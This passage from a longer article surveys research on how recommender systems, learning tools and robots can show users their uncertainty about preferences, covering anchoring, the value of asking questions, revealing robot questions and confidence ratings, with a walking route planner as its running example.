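To produce that sentence, the system would need a measure of uncertainty for each weight, but its current fit gives only a point estimate. Adding one takes little extra calculation, because the fitting procedure already works out how sharply the misfit rises as the weights move away from their best values. A sharper rise means less uncertainty. Inverting the matrix of these curvatures gives approximate standard deviations and correlations for all ten weights.

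The resulting percentages would be harder to get right, because μ also affects the spread. The film experiment ran with μ set to 1, which treats an edit as having a standard deviation of 1. The value that best fitted the affirm-or-remove data afterwards was 0.01, which implies a standard deviation of 10. The same edits could therefore make a profile look fairly certain or almost devoid of information, depending on a setting that the researchers had tuned for accuracy. Counting affirmed choices twice would make it look more certain still. A designer would have to correct for both effects and then check that the predictions were calibrated before showing a number.

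### Showing students what a system thinks they know

Broad categories are also the usual way to handle uncertainty in open learner models, which show students a teaching system's estimate of their knowledge. Demmans Epp and Bull (2015), in *Uncertainty Representation in Visualizations of Learning Analytics for Learners*, surveyed 106 displays designed for students. Uncertainty appeared in 52, but only nine showed it directly, for example with error bounds, probabilities or a category for insufficient data. Far more displays sorted students into levels such as "excellent" or "moderate", which Demmans Epp and Bull say tends to hide uncertainty. A preference profile could easily adopt the insufficient-data category. When a system has no evidence, "We don't know yet whether you like hills" is more honest than "You're indifferent to hills".

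Some open learner models let students dispute the system's estimate. In Mr Collins, a system from 1995, students could compare its assessment with their own confidence, and either side could start a discussion to resolve a difference. Later researchers tested whether just showing the difference helps, using "uncertainty" to mean disagreement between the system and the student. Al-Shanfari, Demmans Epp and Baber (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of uncertainty visualisation in open learner models*, report that students who could see the two views separately used the system more and gained more confidence, though the added confidence is an improvement only if they had too little before.

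In *Visualising alignment to support students' judgment of confidence in open learner models*, Al-Shanfari, Demmans Epp and colleagues (2020) later measured whether students' confidence matched their performance. They analysed data from 32 engineering students revising for a Java test, who answered multiple-choice questions and said how sure they were of each answer. A bar summarised their last five answers, with green for correct and grey for incorrect. For 18 of the students, the colours faded when confidence and correctness disagreed, and they could also open separate bars for confidence and correctness. The other 14 saw the ordinary bar.

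The main measure was the average of confidence minus correctness, where 1 means always sure and always wrong. On the first 25 questions, students with the ordinary bar averaged 0.11, which is slightly overconfident. Those who could see the disagreement averaged −0.04. On the next 25, the averages were −0.02 and −0.03. The display may have helped students judge themselves sooner, but the others caught up with practice. As in the calibration tests, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in this average.

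Al-Shanfari and colleagues also conclude that the display particularly helped low-achieving students to learn, but their results don't support this. The median score of low achievers rose by 16 percentage points both with the display (from 58% to 74%) and without it (from 52% to 68%).

Disagreement between a system and a person doesn't measure the system's uncertainty, because a high-confidence estimate can differ from the person's view, and an estimate based on almost no evidence can match it. In the students' display, the empty part of the bar came closer to showing uncertainty, since the bar was only a fifth full after one answer, whatever its colour.

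Knowledge also differs from preference because it can be checked against correct answers. A preference profile could still show where a walker's words and actions disagree, as long as it doesn't present the disagreement as the walker's mistake. It could show a message such as "You say you like hills, but you've avoided three. Was there another reason?"

### Statements that language models write about people

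Chat assistants can write statements about people without a fixed list of dimensions. In 2025, Shaikh and colleagues published General User Models, a system that turns records of computer use into sentences about a person, each with a confidence score, and revises them as new evidence arrives. They designed it to give AI assistants background information. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues adapted it in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) to show people what a language model could infer from their own ChatGPT histories.

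Monteiro and colleagues' example screen contains the statement "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", with a confidence of 78% and a link to the messages behind it. As with predicted film ratings, a user could read the 78% as the amount of pressure they feel rather than the system's confidence in the statement. The system shows that such a display is possible but not that it works, because Monteiro and colleagues did not report whether the scores were calibrated or whether they affected people's reactions.

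Eighteen regular ChatGPT users each rated about 12 statements, 215 in total. The statements covered their identity, personality, habits, relationships and goals as well as their interests, so only some concerned preferences. Participants agreed that 77% of the statements were accurate. They had picked half of the statements themselves, and the system had selected the other half as the most sensitive, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole profile. On average, participants felt more interested than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one statement.

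Many of the mistakes came from drawing conclusions from too little evidence. One person had asked about something once, and the system described it as a habit. Another had pasted in a job advertisement, and the system treated a detail in it as a fact about them. With the planner, a walker who looks up a route for a visiting friend might find the friend's taste in their own profile. A link to the evidence lets people spot this kind of error at once, which they couldn't do from a percentage.

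People were also uncomfortable that the system had inferred 15 of the 215 statements, even though they rated those 15 as accurate. Some wanted to correct a statement, while others wanted to keep it but restrict who could use it. People were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside tools using the statements than with the chat platform using them.

Any system that learns from edits can misinterpret a deletion. In *From Weights to Words*, a removed statement counts as zero, which pulls the weight towards indifference. But a walker might delete "You avoid streets with bars" because it is true and private. If the planner treats the deletion as a correction, it will start sending them past bars. The planner needs separate buttons for "That's wrong" and "Don't use this", and only the first should count as evidence about taste.

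The system produced an average of 411 statements per person from about 208 messages. Few people would check them all, so the system has to choose which ones to ask about, and it can't treat the rest as confirmed.

### How a profile can confirm itself

So far, we have assumed that the walker's correction is noisy but independent of the planner's estimate. But the walker has usually just read that estimate, and it may have influenced their answer, an effect called anchoring.

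In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether seeing a predicted rating changes the rating people give a film on MovieLens. They randomly raised some predictions, lowered others and left the rest unchanged. People's ratings moved in the same direction as the altered predictions. Sami (2009), in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a lecture that summarises the study, adds that people gave the same rating again for about 60% of films, and were more consistent when they saw an accurate prediction. Sami also notes that a manipulation can partly sustain itself, because the recommender then learns from the ratings it has influenced.

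Anchoring also affects people's opinions of things they have just experienced. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports this effect in laboratory experiments where people rated television programmes after seeing a system's rating. A message saying that a walker would like a detour could similarly influence their opinion of it when they have just finished it.

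Suppose the walker would say "3 minutes" without first seeing a number. The planner shows its estimate of 6 minutes, then treats the walker's answer as independent evidence with a standard deviation of 3 minutes.

| Walker's answer after seeing "6 minutes" | New estimate | New 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3, ignoring the planner's figure | 4.5 minutes | 1.0 to 8.0 minutes |
| 4, moving a third of the way towards it | 5.0 minutes | 1.5 to 8.5 minutes |
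| 6, agreeing without much thought | 6.0 minutes | 2.5 to 9.5 minutes |

The interval narrows from about 10 minutes wide to 7 in every row, although the answer in the last row only repeats the planner's own output. After four such answers, the interval would run from 3.8 to 8.2 minutes. The planner would calculate a probability of more than 90% that the walker's value isn't 3, and its record would show that the user agreed every time.

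People may eventually notice false ratings. *Good ratings gone bad*, an Innovations Report news story about the MovieLens experiments, reports that users lost trust over time in a system that gave such ratings. But this offers little protection when an honest system makes a small error, because users have much less reason to be suspicious.

If people always moved a third of the way towards the number on the screen, the planner could undo the pull by working back from an answer of 4 to the original 3. But *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* found such corrections very problematic, probably because anchoring differs so much between people and items. Someone who really meant 4 would have their answer changed to 3. The study concludes that it is better to prevent anchoring when people give their ratings.

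### Whether showing uncertainty weakens the pull

In the 2013 experiments, the influence of a system's rating depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so showing the system's uncertainty might reduce that influence. A range such as "1 to 11 minutes" also gives the walker no single number to copy.

*Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found that graphical displays of predicted ratings biased people's own ratings less than numerical ones, although no design removed the bias completely. The bias arose partly because the predictions and people's own ratings were on compatible scales, as when a site shows 4.2 stars and then asks for a rating in stars.

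But making a prediction vague doesn't show users how uncertain it is. A bar without numbers may hide the exact estimate and still make the prediction look completely certain. People might also anchor on the middle or one end of a range, and they often see what they want to see in an ambiguous range. None of these studies tested whether stating the confidence in each prediction reduces anchoring.

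An experiment could test whether showing a range makes people's corrections less dependent on the planner's estimate. Researchers could raise the estimate by 2 minutes for a random half of walkers, and show half of each group a range as well. Suppose the raised estimate increases people's answers by an average of 0.8 minutes when they don't see a range. If the increase is only 0.3 minutes when they do, showing uncertainty has weakened the estimate's influence. If it is still 0.8, the range may help people understand the planner but doesn't make their corrections more independent.

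Until somebody runs that experiment, the safest approach is to ask for the walker's preference before showing the estimate. The planner can display the question "How many extra minutes would you walk for a quieter route?" and reveal its estimate afterwards. The walker's answer is then much closer to independent evidence, and a disagreement is informative for both the walker and the system. Answering a question takes more effort than approving a finished statement, so a system might ask first for only a few important preferences. For the rest, it should record which answers people gave after seeing its estimate and give them less weight. It should give no weight to a statement that the walker left unchanged.

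## When to ask, when to act, and what questions reveal

An adaptive system's questions can show users how sure it is, even without a display of its uncertainty. If the planner keeps asking about hills but never about noise, the walker may conclude that it is already sure how they feel about noise. What users can learn from the questions depends on when the system has good reason to ask.

### What an answer is worth

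Suppose the planner must choose between the main road and a quiet route that takes 4 minutes longer. Its best estimate is that this walker would accept 6 extra minutes for quiet, so the quiet route has an expected gain of 2 minutes and the planner should choose it. Asking first helps only if the answer could change that choice, which happens if the walker would accept less than 4 extra minutes.

The eight sampled values used earlier for this detour give a rough idea of how much asking would help. Six are above 4, so knowing them would change nothing. The other two are 1.4 and 3.3 minutes, and in those cases the main road would have been better by 2.6 and 0.7 minutes. Averaged over all eight, that is a saving of about 0.41 minutes. The exact figure for a bell curve is

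value of knowing = s × φ(m/s) − m × (1 − Φ(m/s))

where m is the expected gain (2 minutes), s is the standard deviation (3 minutes), φ is the height of the standard bell curve at m/s, and Φ is the share of that curve below m/s. This gives 3 × 0.319 − 2 × 0.252, or about 0.45 minutes. Decision theorists call this the value of information. Even a perfect answer would save the walker only 27 seconds per trip on average, so a question is worth asking only if it costs less than that, added up over the trips it informs.

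The same formula works for other detours, using the size of the expected gain and ignoring any minus sign.

| Length of detour | Expected gain | Best choice without asking | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | quiet route | 4 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | quiet route | 27 seconds |
| 6 minutes | 0 minutes | either | 72 seconds |
| 9 minutes | −3 minutes | main road | 15 seconds |

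The planner's uncertainty about the walker's taste is the same in all four rows. But an answer is most useful when the two routes look equally good, because it is then most likely to change the decision.

Real answers are worth less than these figures suggest. If the walker's answer has a standard deviation of 3 minutes, as in an earlier example, its value for the 4-minute detour falls from 27 seconds to 12. Over 20 similar trips that adds up to at most 4 minutes, because the planner would learn from the walker's choices anyway.

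The calculation also assumes that the walker follows the suggestion. A walker who can reject a bad suggestion at a glance loses very little, and the rejection gives the planner much the same evidence as an answer to a question would. Asking first makes more sense when a mistake is hard to undo, or when the walker won't notice it until they are halfway along the canal.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

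*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, an email assistant. LookOut estimated the chance that someone reading a message wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether they wanted one, or do nothing. The estimate was about the person's current goal, not a lasting preference.

The value of each action depends on whether the person wants help. Suppose filling in an appointment saves 10 seconds if the person wants it and wastes 10 if they don't, while asking saves 7 seconds if they want it and wastes 1 if they don't. The table uses these invented numbers to show the average number of seconds each action saves.

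| Chance that the person wants an appointment | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 8 | 6.2 | 0 |

With these payoffs, the assistant should do nothing when its confidence is below 12.5%, ask when it is between 12.5% and 75%, and act when it is above 75%. Someone who knew the payoffs could therefore roughly infer the assistant's confidence from what it did. Real users don't know them, so they have to guess whether a question means "I have no idea" or "I'm fairly sure, but a mistake would annoy you".

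LookOut also did less when it had less information. If it couldn't identify an exact time in the message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. A walking planner could similarly suggest "somewhere along the river" and let the walker choose the path.

Robots can also act on their uncertainty, and Losey and O'Malley describe two ways for the coffee-carrying robot to do so. While the user is still correcting it, the robot can choose movements that prompt an informative correction, such as one that shows whether the user minds it being near the table. Once the corrections stop, it can avoid the table entirely as a precaution. But a robot that avoids the table because it is uncertain looks exactly like one that has learned its user wants it to. Likewise, if the planner keeps to the main road out of caution, the walker may conclude that it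 has inferred they don't care about quiet.

### Questions that mislead

The value of information covers only what the system learns. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) also consider what the user learns from the questions. Their example is a robot arm that puts away dishes and learns by showing its user two movements and asking which is better. It has already learned that the user wants the dishes stacked, but not how high above the table to carry them. The clearest test of height compares a path that stays low with one that stays high. But a dish that stays high never reaches the stack, so the user sees one option that stacks the dishes and one that doesn't. They may well conclude that the robot is unsure about stacking too.

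To avoid this, the robot needs a short summary of what it believes. It finds the best movement for each possible preference, much as the planner did with its sampled values, and measures features of those movements, such as height. The summary is the mean and standard deviation of each feature. The mean describes what the robot would do if it started work now, and the standard deviation shows which parts of that behaviour are still undecided. Uncertainty about a preference weight appears in the summary only if it could change what the robot does.

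The robot also needs a model of how people interpret its questions. Habibian's team assumed that people expect the options in a question to resemble what the robot would do. For each question, the robot calculates the mean and standard deviation of the features across the options. D is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the robot's own summary. In this model, the chance that a robot with that summary would ask the question is proportional to e^(−D).

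The first row below is the paper's example of a summary, and the two questions are invented to match. Each cell gives a mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | Distance from the stack | Height | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's summary | 0 (0) | 0.5 (0.3) | |
| One low path that stacks and one high path that doesn't | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.54 |
| Two paths that stack, at different heights | 0 (0) | 0.5 (0.3) | 0 |

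Since e^(−0.54) is 0.58, a robot that knows how to stack is 58% as likely to ask the first question as the second. It would be only 20% as likely to ask three questions like the first in a row as three like the second, so someone who sees three like the first has reason to doubt that the robot has learned to stack.

The robot chooses the question with the highest value of

information gained + λ × probability the person gives to the correct summary

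where λ sets how much it matters to keep the person informed. With λ at 0, the robot asks purely informative questions. With a very large λ, it asks purely revealing ones, which may teach it little. In between, it might compare a path that stays low with one that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes. If the user's preferences are fixed and their answers consistent, the first term shrinks as the robot learns, so its later questions increasingly demonstrate what it has learned.

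In simulations, 100 artificial users found out no more about the robot's learning from informative questions than from random ones. The robot learned about as slowly from revealing questions as from random ones. Questions chosen with the combined formula worked well for both purposes. But the artificial users interpreted questions in exactly the way specified in the robot's model, so this result shows only that the method works if the model is right.

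### What people worked out from a robot's questions

Habibian and colleagues first tested the model in an online survey of 50 people, who watched videos of a robot asking purely revealing questions. The robot was learning how high to move, how close to go to a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. In half of the question sets it was unsure only about height, and in the other half about both height and distance from the ball. After every three questions, people rated how well the robot understood each preference. They correctly gave lower ratings to the preferences the robot was unsure about. However, they weren't teaching the robot their own preferences. The survey also didn't include ordinary questions for comparison, so it shows that people can tell from revealing questions what a robot is unsure about, but not that revealing questions make this easier than ordinary ones do.

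Two later studies did involve participants' own preferences about what a robot should do. In the first, ten people taught a robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. They taught it each task twice, answering eight informative questions one time and eight combined questions the other. They rated the combined questions as easier to answer, more revealing of what the robot had learned, and more focused on particular parts of the task (p < .01 for each). Their ratings of how well the final behaviour matched what they wanted did not differ significantly, but ten participants are too few to establish that the robot learned equally well from both kinds of question. The analysis also appears to treat several ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

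The second study tested what ten new people understood. In one task, sorting cups onto shelves, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve informative questions, people were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences. After twelve combined questions, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position on the shelf but not the cup.

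In the other task, people could stop teaching and put the robot to work whenever they thought it was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. With informative questions, people never became confident enough to stop, and answered all twelve. With combined questions, they stopped after about six. By the earlier calculation, most of the informative robot's questions were a waste of the user's time, although a system that counted only its own learning would have ranked each one as the best available.

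This is the best evidence so far that people can recognise a system's uncertainty about their preferences without seeing a number or a chart, but it comes from ten people and tasks with only a few features. A follow-up survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied one uncertain preference and questions that varied both. Habibian's team expect the second kind to become confusing with more preferences. Some participants in the in-person studies were already unsure which part of a question to focus on, for example when one movement got the height right and the other got the stacking right.

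Revealing questions also need to let people reject both options. If the planner's model of the walker wrongly includes a love of parks, a revealing question about hills will offer a flat park and a hilly park. The walker can see the mistake but can't correct it by choosing either one. The in-person studies offered "I don't know" as a third answer, which isn't the same as "neither of these".

### Showing the belief while acting

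A robot can also state its belief as it moves. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) studied robot arms that a person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. In some trials, a screen showed the probability the robot gave to each object.

In an online study, 25 people watched the start of a robot's movement and chose whether to steer. In an in-person study, ten people used a real robot arm. Both groups steered less when they could see the percentages. The in-person trials ended only when the robot reached the correct object, so the reduction there wasn't simply due to people accepting the wrong object. The researchers also conclude that people intervened more when the robot was wrong, but they report only total steering for these two studies.

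Both studies tested beliefs about goals, not preferences, and the researchers told participants which object to reach. A user with a definite object in mind can see at once that "fork, 80%" is wrong, but a walker who sees "quiet matters more than greenery, 80%" may have to think about whether it is right.

The percentages also change what a user's response means. If the screen shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon, someone who wants the fork has little reason to touch the joystick, but someone who wants the spoon has good reason to push it. Hoegerman and colleagues therefore changed the robot's learning rule so that a push towards an object counts as stronger evidence when the screen has shown a low probability for it. The robot also takes more control the longer the user leaves the joystick alone. Twelve people then tried three kitchen tasks and gave fewer inputs in each with the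 new rule than with the standard one.

It is reasonable to treat the user's inaction as agreement here, unlike with an unedited profile statement, because the user is watching the arm and can stop it with a thumb.

### Letting users say how sure they are

Users may also be unsure of their own answers. *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose robot asks whether it should carry coffee over her keyboard or her headphones. She values both and hesitantly chooses the headphones. A robot that records only the choice may learn that carrying coffee over headphones is fine.

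Their system asks users to rate their confidence in each choice on a four-level scale, from very confident to very uncertain, and learns a smaller difference between the options when the user is less sure. This works like the divisor in the walker's choice rule. If the walker says "I wasn't sure", the planner could use a larger divisor for that choice alone, so that it counts as weaker evidence.

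People use words such as "confident" differently, so the system first calibrates itself to each user. It asks them to imagine that two options are worth particular amounts, then to say which they would choose and how sure they would be. Peng and colleagues report that, in simulations, the system made more accurate predictions than three rival methods did. But the simulated users' confidence depended directly on how much better one option was, which is the relationship the system assumes. Real people can be very sure of a choice between similar options, or hesitate because they don't understand the question.

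*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* used confidence ratings from 1 to 5 to learn which game controller vibrations people liked. It converted ratings to noise in the same way for everyone. The table shows what this conversion implies when one vibration is better than another by 1 unit on the model's scale, ignoring a small allowance for other errors.

| Stated confidence | Modelled chance of choosing the better vibration |
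|---|---|
| 1 (very unsure) | 54% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 (very sure) | almost 100% |

The model gives almost no weight to an answer rated 1 and treats an answer rated 5 as almost certainly correct. A user who habitually presses 5 could badly distort its estimates, which is a good reason to calibrate the ratings for each person.

This study tested people's own preferences. After 40 comparisons, the model correctly predicted 92% of 13 people's choices in further comparisons. But each person made only four of these, including one between the best and worst vibrations and one that repeated an earlier pair in reverse order. Every participant gave confidence ratings, so we can't tell whether the ratings made the model more accurate. Participants disagreed widely about whether the ratings helped them decide.

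The 40 comparisons took nearly 13 minutes on average, or about 19 seconds each, and people rated the workload as low. If one comparison for the walker took as long and was worth 12 seconds per trip, its benefit would exceed the time spent answering by the second trip. But these were volunteers in a single session, and the model doesn't account for fatigue or careless answers. A commuter who faces the same questions every morning will probably lose patience much sooner.

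A single confidence rating also doesn't distinguish indifference from not knowing. If the walker says that the main road and a quiet route 6 minutes longer are equally good, that is strong evidence that the value they place on quiet is close to 6 minutes, whereas "I don't know" provides almost none.

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of collecting opinions, all of which included an "I don't know" option. The 360 participants helped a system summarise news articles or adjust the colours of photographs. The photograph task concerned people's own tastes, while the summaries also had to be accurate. Neither task showed participants what the system had inferred about them.

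For the summaries, people who had to give a strict ranking answered "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could rank options as tied. The difference was less clear for photographs. Many of the "I don't know" answers were therefore probably ties that people had no other way to express. People expressed the most ties when they could also leave gaps in the ranking to show how far apart the options were. Choosing between two options was the quickest method per round, but ranking several took no longer per option.

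The software discarded the ties and "I don't know" answers from the ranking interfaces because its learning method couldn't use them. The planner shouldn't ask for such answers unless it can learn from them. Ou and colleagues suggest that a system could avoid asking about options that people have already called equal. By contrast, Peng's system is designed to ask more about areas where people were unsure. That makes sense when someone hasn't made up their mind, but if they hesitate because two routes suit them equally well, a better answer would be of almost no use.

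### When the system doesn't ask

The survey participants who watched the robot rated it as more certain about features that its questions kept the same, and in that study they were right. But a system may leave a feature out of its questions for other reasons. The planner might never ask about hills because all the routes near the walker's home are flat, or because nobody included hills in its model. The walker might then assume the planner has learned that they hate climbing, and discover the mistake when it suggests a steep route on holiday.

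None of these studies tested what people conclude when a system stops asking questions, but people may well think it has finished learning. The planner should also stop when further answers wouldn't be worth the walker's time. If the commute only offers 1-minute detours, even a perfect answer is worth just 4 seconds per trip, so the planner should hardly ever ask, even though its model still leaves open whether the walker's value is 2 minutes or 10. If the planner also hides its weaker suggestions, the walker has even less reason to suspect that it is still uncertain.

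A short message could prevent the misunderstanding: "I'll stop asking for now. I still don't know how you feel about longer detours, but it makes little difference on your way to work." The planner can start asking again when the walker plans a Sunday route with a 6-minute detour, because the same uncertainty then makes an answer worth up to 72 seconds.
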